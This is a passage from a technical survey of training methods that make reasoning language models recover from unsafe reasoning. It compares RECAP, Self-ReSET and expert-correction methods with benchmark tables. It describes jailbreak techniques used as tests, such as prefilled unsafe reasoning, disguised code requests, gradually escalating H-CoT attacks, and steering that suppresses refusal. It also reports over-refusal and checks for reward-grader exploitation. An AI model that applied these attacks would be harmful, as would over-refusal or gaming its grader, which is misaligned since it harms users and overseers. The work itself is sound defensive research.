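where the sum runs over every token the model wrote in the group, and N is the number of those tokens. ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that wrote the reply. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.28 with 1.28. Once a token in a successful reply has become 28% more probable, making it more probable still brings no further gain until the model writes fresh replies.

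Earlier algorithms usually set the upper limit at 1.2. DAPO raises it because a tight limit mainly slows increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. The tokens needed to start a recovery after 500 words of unsafe reasoning are likely to have low probability at first. A token with a probability of 1% takes about 16 rounds to reach 50% at the higher limit and about 22 at the lower one.

RECAP discards a group of replies if every reward is zero or every reward is above a threshold, because the model learns little from such a group. Prefixes can make these groups much less common. With yes-or-no rewards, if a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, all 16 replies are refusals in 85% of groups, and most of the computation is wasted. If a prefix lowers the chance of a safe answer to 60%, nearly every group contains both successes and failures. A prefix from which the model never recovers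 would not help, because every reply would fail and every group would be discarded.

DAPO lacks the KL penalty that, in Young's analysis, keeps a model close to its base behaviour late in a harmful answer. RECAP's gains don't depend on DAPO in particular, though, since they were about as large with GRPO, an older algorithm.

### Results with and without a supplied prefix

The main comparison is with DAPO on the same requests and rewards but without any prefixes. Peng and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-distilled models, DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B, and averaged the results of three runs. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of answers that were safe, the next two the percentage that were helpful, and the last two the percentage that were correct.

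| Test | DSLlama-8B, DAPO | DSLlama-8B, RECAP | DSQwen-14B, DAPO | DSQwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, unsafe reasoning supplied | 79.23 | 98.70 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| StrongREJECT, no prefix | 96.81 | 99.68 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| WildJailbreak, no prefix | 72.90 | 88.75 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Fortress, no prefix | 68.86 | 86.84 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
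| Fortress, harmless requests | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 97.60 |
| MATH500 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 88.80 | 90.00 |
| GSM8K | 93.71 | 93.72 | 97.19 | 97.77 |

The first row is closest to the training data, because its prefixes came from DSQwen-1.5B and the training prefixes came from DSQwen-7B, a different model in the same family. WildJailbreak and Fortress, two sets of jailbreak prompts, are more important tests because the trained model wrote its full replies without a prefix.

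RECAP still helped when the model wrote its own replies, but less than when it continued from supplied prefixes. On the supplied prefixes, it cut the share of unsafe answers by 94% for DSLlama-8B and 90% for DSQwen-14B. On the two jailbreak sets, where the model wrote its own replies, the cuts ranged from 38% to 63%. The comparison is rough because the tests use different requests, but Sel and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with supervised examples.

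Ordinary DAPO made DSLlama-8B refuse too often. Its helpfulness on XSTest fell from 90.4 before training to 78.0, whereas RECAP kept it at 91.9. The over-cautious prefixes probably prevented this drop, although DAPO caused no such drop in DSQwen-14B. Mathematics scores barely changed. On a harder competition set, RECAP beat DAPO by 3.3 points with DSLlama-8B, a difference of one problem out of 30.

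A model can also learn to score well with its grader without becoming safer. To check for this, three people re-scored 250 answers to StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak requests. They judged 82.0% of the DAPO model's answers safe and 92.8% of the RECAP model's. The grader used as the safety reward in training gave 81.6% and 92.8%, so there is no sign that RECAP had learned to exploit it. The gain for DSLlama-8B shrank from 16 points to 9 on WildJailbreak and from 18 to 11 on Fortress when the grader returned only a yes or no.

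DSLlama-8B scored higher on safety with RECAP than with DAPO against three different kinds of attack, none of which appeared in training. For requests disguised as code to complete, its scores were 52–63% with DAPO and 79–85% with RECAP. Scores rose from 61% to 84% for requests rewritten into innocent-looking scenarios, and from 71% to 88% for optimised strings.

Peng and colleagues also trained DSLlama-8B to use the reset token from *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. The model scored 67.5% when it started from supplied unsafe reasoning, lower than even plain DAPO, and 74.0% on WildJailbreak. Resets worked very well against supplied openings in the original tests on chat models, but that success may not extend to long reasoning.

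### Choosing the prefixes

Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests given a prefix, the length of the prefix and its source. For these tests, they trained DSLlama-8B on the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests alone and supplied prefixes only for the harmful ones. The last column shows helpfulness, and the others show safety.

| Setting | StrongREJECT, prefix supplied | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest |
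|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefixes | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 |
| Prefix on 25% of harmful requests | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 |
| Prefix on 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 |
| Prefix on 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 |
| Prefix on 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 |
| 100 words | 92.97 | 73.85 | 79.77 | 92.40 |
| 300 words | 96.81 | 79.45 | 82.44 | 92.00 |
| 500 words | 98.39 | 83.71 | 82.99 | 91.20 |
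| 700 words | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.45 | 86.80 |

Peng and colleagues recommend supplying a prefix half the time as the best balance between safety and helpfulness. Supplying one three quarters of the time worked better for jailbreak resistance alone. Supplying one every time lowered both jailbreak scores compared with three quarters, and also lowered helpfulness, probably because the model then never practises starting its own reasoning about a harmful request.

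In the 25% row, the score with supplied reasoning rose by nearly eight points, while the WildJailbreak score fell slightly and the Fortress score hardly changed. A model can therefore become much better at recovering from other models' reasoning without becoming safer when it writes everything itself, so prefilling tests alone can be a misleading measure of recovery training.

A 500-word prefix gave a better balance than a 700-word one, which raised the Fortress score but lowered helpfulness on XSTest by more than four points. Even 500 words, or roughly 650 tokens, is long compared with what these models write. After RECAP training, DSQwen-14B's reasoning averaged 367 and 441 tokens on the two jailbreak sets. Much of the practice therefore takes place later in the reasoning than the model would normally reach on its own.

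Some of the smaller differences may be noise. If the two series used the same defaults for everything else, the run with a 50% share and the run with 500 words had identical settings, yet they differ by 4.5 points on WildJailbreak.

The source of the prefix had the largest effect. In separate runs on other training requests, unsafe prefixes raised the WildJailbreak score to 89.5%, compared with 63.4% without prefixes. Safe prefixes raised it to only 33.9%, up from 24.4% before training. When the prefix already concludes that the model should refuse, the model only has to follow it to earn the reward, and it learns little about reaching that conclusion.

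Changing the model that wrote the unsafe prefixes made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B reached 90.7% on WildJailbreak when trained on prefixes from DSQwen-7B and 89.9% with prefixes from a small Llama model, compared with 80.7% with plain DAPO. RECAP is therefore unlikely to teach only a reaction to one model's writing style. A developer can also generate the prefixes once and reuse them for other models.

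### Re-checking, and attempts to defeat it

RECAP makes models reconsider their reasoning more often. On WildJailbreak, with no prefix supplied, the RECAP model did so in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the DAPO model. In one example, the request hid the name of a rifle part in unusual characters. Both models decoded it, but the DAPO model went on to look for designs, while the RECAP model noted that providing them could be illegal and reversed course.

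Peng and colleagues divided the reasoning that the model added after a supplied prefix into quarters and located the first re-check. It came in the first quarter for 31% of prompts, the second for 32%, the third for 25% and the last for 12%. If the model were only reacting to the point where the supplied text stops, it should reconsider almost at once, so it evidently doesn't need that point as an immediate cue. But many of these re-checks come after the model has continued the unsafe reasoning for some time, and an agent that acts as it reasons may already have done harm by then.

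Both DAPO models answered more than 70% of WildJailbreak prompts safely, so in a large share of cases they reached a safe answer without visibly re-checking their reasoning. The re-check rates don't show how many re-checks followed reasoning that was unsafe to begin with.

Two further tests were meant to bypass the re-check. In the first, someone else wrote all the reasoning, and the model could write only the final answer. The RECAP models gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% for the DAPO models. Since the model wrote no reasoning in this test, RECAP must also have changed how it writes answers. The second test restarted the unsafe reasoning up to three times after the model had recovered. RECAP's safety score fell from 98.7% to 97.4%, and DAPO's from 79.2% to 69.7%.

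### Why practice after a prefix might help without one

The runs in which every harmful request had a prefix give the clearest evidence of carry-over. The model never practised answering a harmful request from the beginning, but it scored 80.4% on WildJailbreak without a prefix, 11 points more than the model trained without prefixes.

A similar effect occurs in mathematics. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, took problems that a model almost never solved, supplied the start of a correct solution and trained the model with reinforcement learning to finish it. Training only on problems with a supplied start also made the model much better at solving them from scratch. They call this back-generalization and attribute it to shared parameters, since the same weights produce the reply with or without the supplied start. The model often ended up with a different strategy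 from the one in the supplied text, so it had not simply memorised that text.

Correct prefixes helped in the mathematics study but did harm in the safety study. Both results make sense if a prefix is useful when it puts the model in a state where some of its attempts succeed and others fail. A model fails every attempt at a very hard problem until it gets a correct prefix to start from. A partly trained model already responds safely to a plain harmful request nearly every time, so it needs an unsafe prefix to make it fail often enough to learn something.

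Setlur and colleagues prove that training on prefixes doesn't change which policy is best when starting from scratch, provided that the prefixes come from correct solutions an optimal policy could have written. This guarantee doesn't extend to RECAP, whose prefixes a perfectly safe model would never write. Such a model could behave safely whenever it starts from scratch and still follow unsafe reasoning to the end if someone supplied it.

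Shared parameters allow carry-over but don't determine what carries over. One candidate is a general habit of re-checking reasoning, which would help whether the model or another model wrote it. If the model has such a habit, it seems to apply it mainly where safety might be at stake. With RECAP, DSQwen-14B used about a quarter more tokens to reason about harmless but dangerous-sounding requests than with DAPO, but slightly fewer to reason about mathematics.

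Another possible explanation is that the RECAP model reaches unsafe states less often. Working through hundreds of bad arguments may teach it to assess requests better, so that its own reasoning is safer from the start. The safety scores are based on final answers, so they can't distinguish this from better recovery. Learning to recognise text by another author could alone explain the model's scores with supplied reasoning, but not its gains on jailbreak prompts.

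RECAP may also do better because the model learns more from each harmful request. Plain DAPO brought DSLlama-8B to 96.8% on direct harmful requests, so late in training most groups of replies to such requests probably contained little to learn from. On WildJailbreak, the DAPO model was ahead early on, and RECAP overtook it as DAPO's progress slowed, as expected if DAPO was running out of useful examples. The DAPO baseline used the same requests as RECAP, which controls for the data but not for how much the model could learn from them. Harder training requests without any prefix might therefore have produced some of the same improvement. Testing this would require a comparison run with such requests and an equal number of groups containing both good and bad answers.

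The effect also varies between models. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-ReSET, ran RECAP with different training requests and a yes-or-no reward. On WildJailbreak, DSLlama-8B scored 93.0% with RECAP and 87.8% with plain DAPO, while Qwen3-8B scored 80.2% with RECAP and 82.8% with plain DAPO. They suggest that a stronger reasoner gains less from a fixed set of outside prefixes because its own reasoning differs more from them, and they therefore argue for training on the model's own failures.

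## Reinforcement learning that starts from the model's own unsafe reasoning

Self-ReSET trains a model on unsafe reasoning that the model recently wrote. The training system detects where the reasoning turns unsafe, saves the text up to that point, and later has the model continue from there. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on DSQwen-7B, DSLlama-8B and Qwen3-8B.

### How Self-ReSET works

The training set contains 3,000 plainly worded requests, half harmful and half harmless. Training runs in rounds of 64 prompts:

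1. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, writing its reasoning and then an answer.
2. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels every token of the reasoning as safe, controversial or unsafe, judging all the text up to that token. Two labels in a row other than "safe" mark the reasoning as an error.
3. The system cuts the reasoning at the first token with such a label.
4. The request and the unsafe prefix enter a buffer with room for 256 of them. Once the buffer is full, each new prefix pushes out the oldest.
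5. The next rounds start from the stored prefixes and return to fresh prompts only when the buffer is empty. The model writes 16 continuations from each prefix.
6. A related guard model labels the final answers. A safe answer to a harmful request earns 1, and so does a safe answer to a harmless request, provided it isn't a refusal. Everything else earns 0.

As in RECAP, the training algorithm is DAPO, and the loss covers only the tokens the model wrote after the prefix. The guard doesn't check continuations from stored prefixes, so any further unsafe reasoning in them never enters the buffer.

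The model gets less recovery practice as it improves. Before training, DSQwen-7B answered about 60% of direct harmful requests unsafely. At that rate, a round with 32 harmful prompts would produce about 300 unsafe answers in 512 attempts, enough to fill the buffer and supply the next four rounds. At a safety score of 98%, the same round would produce about ten.

### DAgger without an expert

Self-ReSET has the same basic loop as DAgger, but no expert says what the model should have done.

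| Step | DAgger | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting states | The learner acts, and the system records every state it visits | The model writes its reasoning, and a guard picks one state from each unsafe attempt |
| Finding the right action | The expert marks it | The model tries 16 continuations, and the reward shows which ended well |
| Storing | All data from all rounds | The latest 256 prefixes |
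| Training | The learner imitates the expert's actions | The successful continuations become more probable |

DAgger can keep its old data because each stored state comes with the expert's action, which stays correct as the learner changes. Self-ReSET stores only the state, which is of little use once the model no longer reaches similar states.

Self-ReSET does not use an expert, so DAgger's bound on how much worse a learner does than its expert does not apply. This avoids the danger of learning from a bad expert, such as a chat model that continues harmful text once someone else has begun it, but the model has to find a way to recover by itself before training can reinforce that recovery.

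### How reliably the guard finds unsafe reasoning

Zhang and colleagues checked the guard against GPT-4o's judgements on 2,935 prefixes from WildJailbreak prompts. GPT-4o agreed with 94.2% of the guard's alarms. That figure overstates the guard's accuracy, because about 88% of the prefixes were unsafe. The published error counts imply that the guard missed about 35% of the unsafe prefixes and flagged about 30% of the safe ones. If half the prefixes had been unsafe, about 68% of the alarms would have been correct at the same error rates. False alarms probably make up a larger share of the buffer late in training, when unsafe reasoning is rarer.

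A false alarm from the guard does little damage, because the reward depends on the request and the final answer. If the guard flags safe reasoning about a harmless request, the model still has to give a useful answer to earn its reward. Missed cases matter more, because the model gets no practice recovering from kinds of failure the guard never flags.

Cutting at the first flagged token also makes the model practice recovering early, while it can still prevent most of the harm. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which retry a task from the turn where they first went wrong. That method also depends on finding the right turn, and retries are less effective when the agent picks the wrong one.

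### Results on three models

The table compares Self-ReSET with RECAP and with plain DAPO. The first three columns of scores show the percentage of safe answers to jailbreak prompts, with no prefix supplied. Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to write such prompts, and here it wrote them from StrongREJECT requests. The last column shows the percentage of harmless requests that the tested model answered.

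| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Jailbreak-R1 | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-7B | Plain DAPO | 70.5 | 66.4 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| DSQwen-7B | RECAP | 74.9 | 69.5 | 83.7 | 94.0 |
| DSQwen-7B | Self-ReSET | 91.3 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 96.4 |
| DSLlama-8B | Plain DAPO | 87.8 | 74.2 | 94.9 | 91.2 |
| DSLlama-8B | RECAP | 93.0 | 81.5 | 96.3 | 94.4 |
| DSLlama-8B | Self-ReSET | 94.6 | 87.7 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
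| Qwen3-8B | Plain DAPO | 82.8 | 62.7 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 80.2 | 62.5 | 90.3 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-ReSET | 95.1 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 96.4 |

On WildJailbreak, Self-ReSET beat RECAP by about 15 points or more on two models but by only 1.6 points on DSLlama-8B. The test has 250 prompts, so that gap is four prompts and could easily be chance. The six-point gap on Fortress is better evidence of an advantage on that model. LlamaGuard 3, which judged the safety of the answers, was not the guard used in training, so the gains are unlikely to come from exploiting the training guard.

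Self-ReSET achieved this safety without relying on extra refusals. It answered slightly more harmless requests than RECAP on all three models, though on Qwen3-8B it answered two points fewer than plain DAPO. Its scores on a mathematics competition were at least as high as plain DAPO's.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on H-CoT, a set of attacks built from reasoning collected from DeepSeek-R1. The attacks introduce harmful intent gradually, through steps that make the request look less serious than it is. DSQwen-7B answered 23.5% of them safely after training with Self-ReSET and 2.0% after training with RECAP. For DSLlama-8B, the figures were 37% and 10.5%. Both models still failed on most of the attacks, but training on their own failures also helped them with reasoning written by another model.

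In another test, the models had to continue from unsafe reasoning of various lengths. The first number in each cell is the safety score after 50 tokens of that reasoning, and the second is the score after all of it.

| Training | DSQwen-7B | DSLlama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7, 8.4 | 17.9, 13.0 | 7.5, 2.8 |
| Plain DAPO | 31.3, 11.5 | 52.8, 22.0 | 56.6, 40.6 |
| RECAP | 38.9, 14.5 | 72.4, 40.7 | 60.4, 40.6 |
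| Self-ReSET | 74.8, 39.7 | 82.1, 63.4 | 87.7, 81.1 |

Self-ReSET did best at every reasoning length. Qwen3-8B scored nearly as well after the full reasoning as after 50 tokens, while DSQwen-7B's score fell by almost half.

The prefixes that Zhang and colleagues describe as the model's own almost certainly come from the original models, before any safety training. The scores are consistent with a fixed number of prefixes for each model, whatever its training: 131 for DSQwen-7B, 123 for DSLlama-8B and 106 for Qwen3-8B. Those numbers are close to how many of the 250 WildJailbreak prompts each original model answered unsafely. The comparison is fair because every version of a model faced the same cases, but it provides little evidence about the failures that a trained model still produces.

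Self-ReSET also reached higher safety than plain DAPO with fewer training prompts, which is useful when harmful requests are hard to collect. But fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less computation. If all 16 attempts at one prompt turn unsafe, they can supply 16 prefixes for another 256 attempts.

### What the comparison with RECAP isolates

Self-ReSET and plain DAPO use the same prompts, rewards and algorithm, so the gap between them is good evidence that replaying failures helps. The comparison with RECAP is supposed to show something narrower, that a model's own failures are better material than someone else's. Too much else differs between the two methods for that:

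- RECAP cuts every prefix at 500 words, and Self-ReSET cuts at the first sign of trouble.
- RECAP gives prefixes to half the requests, whereas Self-ReSET concentrates on requests that the model has just got wrong.
- RECAP's prefixes stay fixed throughout training, while Self-ReSET keeps replacing its own.
- RECAP also gives over-cautious prefixes to harmless requests.

The results for DSQwen-7B count against the idea that RECAP did worse because another model wrote its unsafe prefixes. RECAP's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the method and used DSQwen-7B to write the prefixes for all three models. DSQwen-7B therefore trained on prefixes it had written itself before training, yet it is the model on which RECAP fell furthest behind, by 16 points on WildJailbreak. On DSLlama-8B, which trained on another model's prefixes, RECAP nearly caught up. The age of the prefixes, their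 length and the choice of requests could still explain the results.

The rebuilt RECAP may also be weaker than the original. It did not help Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak, although Peng and colleagues saw a clear gain on Qwen3-4B. The different training requests or the yes-or-no reward may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues do not report two runs that would make the comparison cleaner. The first would keep Self-ReSET's guard, cutting rule and buffer, but fill the buffer with another model's failures on the same requests. The second would use the model's own failures from the first round and never replace them.

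They also measured a recovery rate, the share of unsafe reasoning that still ended in a safe answer. Self-ReSET's was the highest on all three models, but these rates are hard to compare because each covers a different set of cases. Suppose 60 prompts are easy to recover from and 40 are hard. Model A's reasoning turns unsafe on all 100 and recovers only on the easy ones, for a rate of 60%. Model B's reasoning turns unsafe only on the hard ones and recovers on ten of them, for a rate of 25%. Model B has the lower rate even though it gives fewer harmful answers (30 rather than 40) and does better on the hard prompts.

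The same guard also selects the training prefixes and the cases for this measurement, so failures it doesn't detect are missing from both. Some of the cases it detects may be mild. In one example, a prompt asks for a puzzle that decodes into a way to fool a breathalyser. The Self-ReSET model's reasoning describes this as "a bit concerning", speculates that the user may be a student curious about countermeasures, then considers the risk of misuse and refuses. Zhang and colleagues present the speculation as the unsafe part, but recovering from it is much easier than recovering from a half-written method.

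### When the model's own failures become rare

Training on a model's own failures gets harder as the failures disappear. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, it takes about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, because

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95

If the model failed about once in 10,000 attempts, filling a buffer with 256 failures would take about 2.6 million attempts. Three passes through Self-ReSET's 1,500 harmful requests, with 16 attempts at each, would give 72,000 attempts and about seven failures.

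Rates this low are common for direct requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies from each of five models to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always took its most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled randomly 10,000 times per request. The figures for the newer Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%, so for 82% of requests, 10,000 replies contained no harmful answer to learn from.

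None of the five models was a reasoning model. Unsafe reasoning should be more common than harmful answers, because some unsafe reasoning still ends in a safe answer. A developer of reasoning models may therefore find usable prefixes sooner than these figures suggest.

### Ways to produce more failures

An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before or during training, fails more often than the current model and writes in much the same style, but training may have since removed those failures. Self-ReSET also uses slightly old text, since a prefix can stay in the buffer for several rounds. The RECAP run on DSQwen-7B is the extreme case because all its prefixes come from before training. Its poor result suggests that old prefixes lose value, but the evidence is weak because the methods also differ in other ways.

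Changing the prompt can make unsafe output more likely without changing the model. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Adversarial prompts can raise this chance deliberately. The current model generates every token of the resulting prefix, so the prefix is on-policy for the new prompt, though people might never phrase the request that way. Pasting the prefix under the original wording would make it off-policy again.

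A third option is to alter a copy of the model. Angell and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations as it writes, in this case one that makes refusal less likely. They wanted to measure the original model's failure rate, so they corrected for the change:

estimated failure rate = average of [ harmful (1 or 0) × π_original(reply) / π_steered(reply) ]

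This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The ratio in the formula also measures how far each reply departs from the original model. If the steered copy gives harmful answers 40% of the time and the original does so once in 10,000, the average ratio for a harmful reply is 0.00025. A developer could use these ratios to pick the failures the current model is most likely to produce itself. Angell and colleagues also had the steered copy write only the first tokens and the original model write the rest, which keeps the rest of the reply on-policy.

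Raising the sampling temperature is simpler. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model refuses with probability 0.9999 and complies otherwise, a temperature of 2 raises the chance of complying to about 1%. But it also flattens the probabilities for every later token, so the text soon contains errors the model would hardly ever make at its normal setting. Using the higher temperature only for the first few tokens would limit the damage. Qi and colleagues found high failure rates with unusual sampling settings, which shows that the approach produces failures, but not that training on those failures helps.

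Each of these methods searches for failures in its own way and may miss failures that another would find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that results can transfer unreliably from one search method to another, and that finding a failure doesn't show how likely it is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also treats importance sampling as a way to reduce the compute needed for repeated sampling. A developer can still train on an unlikely prefix, but can't assume that the prefixes a search finds occur in the same proportions as the model's real failures.

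### When nearly every attempt to recover fails

Starting from a stored prefix guarantees that the model reaches the unsafe state, but training also needs it to recover sometimes. If it recovers 1% of the time, the chance that 16 attempts contain a success is

1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15%

In the other 85% of cases, all the rewards are 0 and DAPO discards the group. The chance of at least one success rises to 47% with 64 attempts and to 95% with about 300. DAgger doesn't have this problem, because the expert supplies the right action even if the learner would never have tried it.

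Cutting the unsafe reasoning early helps because the model recovers more often from shorter prefixes. Before training, Qwen3-8B recovered from 7.5% of 50-token prefixes and 2.8% of complete unsafe reasoning. If every prefix had the average recovery rate, 71% of groups would contain a success with 50-token prefixes, compared with 37% with complete reasoning. Recovery rates vary across prefixes, so the true shares are lower, and the hardest prefixes produce almost no learning.

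Giving the model more attempts can help, but it takes a lot of compute. Setlur and colleagues worked with mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 512 attempts. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 64 improved ordinary reinforcement learning only slowly. When they supplied part of a correct solution, accuracy stayed near zero until the supplied text included the key idea, and then jumped. In recovery training, the equivalent would be to supply the first few words of a correction and let the model continue.

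### Why ordinary reinforcement learning leaves these states alone

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, studied the same weakness in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They looked for short phrases in a model's reasoning that predict a wrong answer. When OLMo2-1B, a small open model, worked on school mathematics, many of these phrases expressed self-correction. Attempts containing "Let's recheck" succeeded 5.6% of the time, and those containing "there's a mistake" 6.2%. The phrases don't cause the failures, but they mark states from which the model seldom recovers. A model can write "Let's recheck" without being able to carry out the check, which is a reason not to count re-checks as recoveries.

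Over 210 training steps, the model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 0.2% to 47%. The share of attempts that entered these failure states stayed between 5% and 7%, and the success rate from them rose only as fast as overall accuracy. Yet for 46% of the questions where an attempt entered one of these states, at least one of the model's other attempts was correct, so the model could often solve problems that it failed to solve from these states. Wang and Chen argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model how to continue from a state only through the successful continuations it samples, and very few continuations from these states succeed.

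Restarting from the failure state produces more successful recoveries. If 6% of attempts reach that state and 5% of those recover, 1,000 attempts from the beginning produce about three recoveries. Starting all 1,000 attempts there produces about 50. Restarting this way is a large part of what Self-ReSET adds to plain DAPO, but it can't help if the recovery rate is close to zero.

In the safety results, two of the three models similarly learned mostly to avoid unsafe reasoning, and improved much less at recovering from it. Plain DAPO raised DSQwen-7B's score on WildJailbreak from 48.1% to 70.5%, but raised its score after complete unsafe reasoning only from 8.4% to 11.5%. DSLlama-8B's scores rose from 48.8% to 87.8% and from 13.0% to 22.0%, respectively. Qwen3-8B's score after complete unsafe reasoning rose from 2.8% to 40.6%, so ordinary training can sometimes teach recovery too.

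Wang and Chen applied their remedy before reinforcement learning. They searched OLMo2's original training text for the failure phrases and took passages of about 2,000 tokens around each match. They trained the model to predict 35 million tokens of this text, then repeated the same reinforcement learning. They trained a control model on the same amount of text, found with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

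The targeted text beat the control text in 10 of 11 settings, though usually by a small margin. Averaged over three runs, OLMo2-1B scored 38.2% on school mathematics with the targeted text, 36.2% with the control text and 37.4% with neither. Wang and Chen treat differences below about one point as noise, so the 0.8-point gain over no extra text may be noise. Adding more text could lower scores sharply. A billion tokens of it cut Qwen3-4B's average score before reinforcement learning from 37.5% to 18.8%.

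The remedy did little for self-correction. OLMo2-1B wrote "Let's recheck" almost four times as often afterward, but the success rate of those attempts rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. Specific skills improved more in the best cases, with Qwen3-4B's success rate after the phrase "the inverse of A" rising from 0% to 49.9%. But across all the phrases used to search for Qwen3-4B's training text, the success rate fell slightly in both runs that Wang and Chen measured. They argue that a text can show how to invert a matrix, but a re-check helps only if the model can identify what went wrong in the problem at hand.

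Recovery from unsafe reasoning may be closer to the matrix case than to the re-check. Once a model detects that it is helping with a crime, it doesn't have to find the exact step where its reasoning went wrong, because a refusal is a good continuation from almost any point. Written examples can teach the model to refuse this way before reinforcement learning begins, which raises the success rate enough for some attempts to earn a reward. Sel and colleagues got their best results in that order.

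## Choosing who writes the correction

Suppose a model recovers from a certain unsafe prefix 1% of the time, a copy with extra safety instructions 40% of the time, and a stronger model 95% of the time. A developer could have any of the three write the correction. If the model learns to imitate one of the other two perfectly, it will recover from that prefix exactly as often as its teacher does. Rewarding the model's own attempts doesn't impose this limit, but learning has to start from the 1% that succeed. It is also slow, because a yes-or-no reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and about 0.08 bits when 1% of attempts succeed, whereas a teacher can supply a target for every token.

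Developers seldom know these rates in advance, and published comparisons of authors usually change the prefixes or the amount of data as well.

### An expert that takes over

In on-policy expert corrections, the student (the model in training) starts work on a software bug, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The software rewrites the history in the expert's usual format, and the expert gets no hint that another model wrote the earlier turns. The expert then works until it submits a patch. Lauffer and colleagues keep only the runs whose patches pass all the tests, and they compute the loss on the expert's turns alone. Letting the expert finish makes it possible to test whether its actions worked, which DAgger can't do because nobody carries out the actions the expert marks.

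The larger, 32-billion-parameter student learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs, it fixed 31.2% before this training and 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert runs. When 961 takeovers replaced about a third of those runs, it fixed 40.0%, or 20 more bugs. In a smaller comparison, takeovers after turn 15 gave 32.6% and takeovers in the first six turns gave 31.0%, a difference of only eight bugs.

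Two further results are useful for safety. Including the student's own turns in the loss lowered the larger student's score from 40.0% to 31.8%, which removed nearly all the benefit, even though every run had ended in success. (The 7-billion-parameter student scored the same either way.) Some runs that passed the tests were also poor training data, because the student had read the same files over and over before solving an easy bug. Such runs made up under 4% of the larger student's data, but leaving them in lowered its score to 36.4%. A safety developer who keeps every continuation that ends in a refusal could make the same mistake, because some will contain a good deal of harmful text before the refusal.

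### An expert that marks every turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm:

1. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts. The teacher's share is 100% in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three.
2. The teacher also writes down what it would do at every turn, including the turns on which the student acts.
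3. Runs that don't end in a valid patch drop out.
4. The student learns to produce the teacher's action in every state of the remaining runs.

In a second version, the student acts alone for up to 40 turns, and then the teacher finishes the run. This resembles on-policy expert corrections, except that the student also learns from what the teacher would have done during the student's turns.

The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified bugs that each of two students fixed. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the student's own runs. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here on a smaller set of 293 tasks.

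| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The supervised baseline had 684 successful runs to learn from, while the mixed method could use up to 2,560, so some of the gap between them may come from the amount of data. Better evidence comes from the KL divergence between student and teacher in states the 4-billion-parameter student reached by itself. It fell from 0.27 to 0.10 under supervised fine-tuning but rose to about 0.126 with further training, whereas it stayed near 0.10 with the mixed method.

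The best method was less on-policy than at least one alternative. When the teacher takes at least 60% of turns, the chance that any given five consecutive turns all belong to the student is at most 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The student therefore mainly practices repairing isolated slips and gets little experience of what follows a long series of its own mistakes.

Both methods need a working environment for every run. Li and colleagues' method also needs an answer from the teacher at every turn, for up to 100 turns, even if the answer is not used. Takeovers require less work from the expert, which does nothing until it takes control. Both methods can use a closed commercial model as the teacher because they need only its text, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities.

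These results measure coding competence. A run succeeds if the code passes its tests, and neither paper measures whether an agent abandons a harmful course of action. Applying the same methods to safety would require a sandbox in which the student can make dangerous mistakes without causing real harm. It would also require an expert that acts safely when it takes over a half-finished harmful task, which a skilled programmer may not do.

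### A copy of the model with extra instructions

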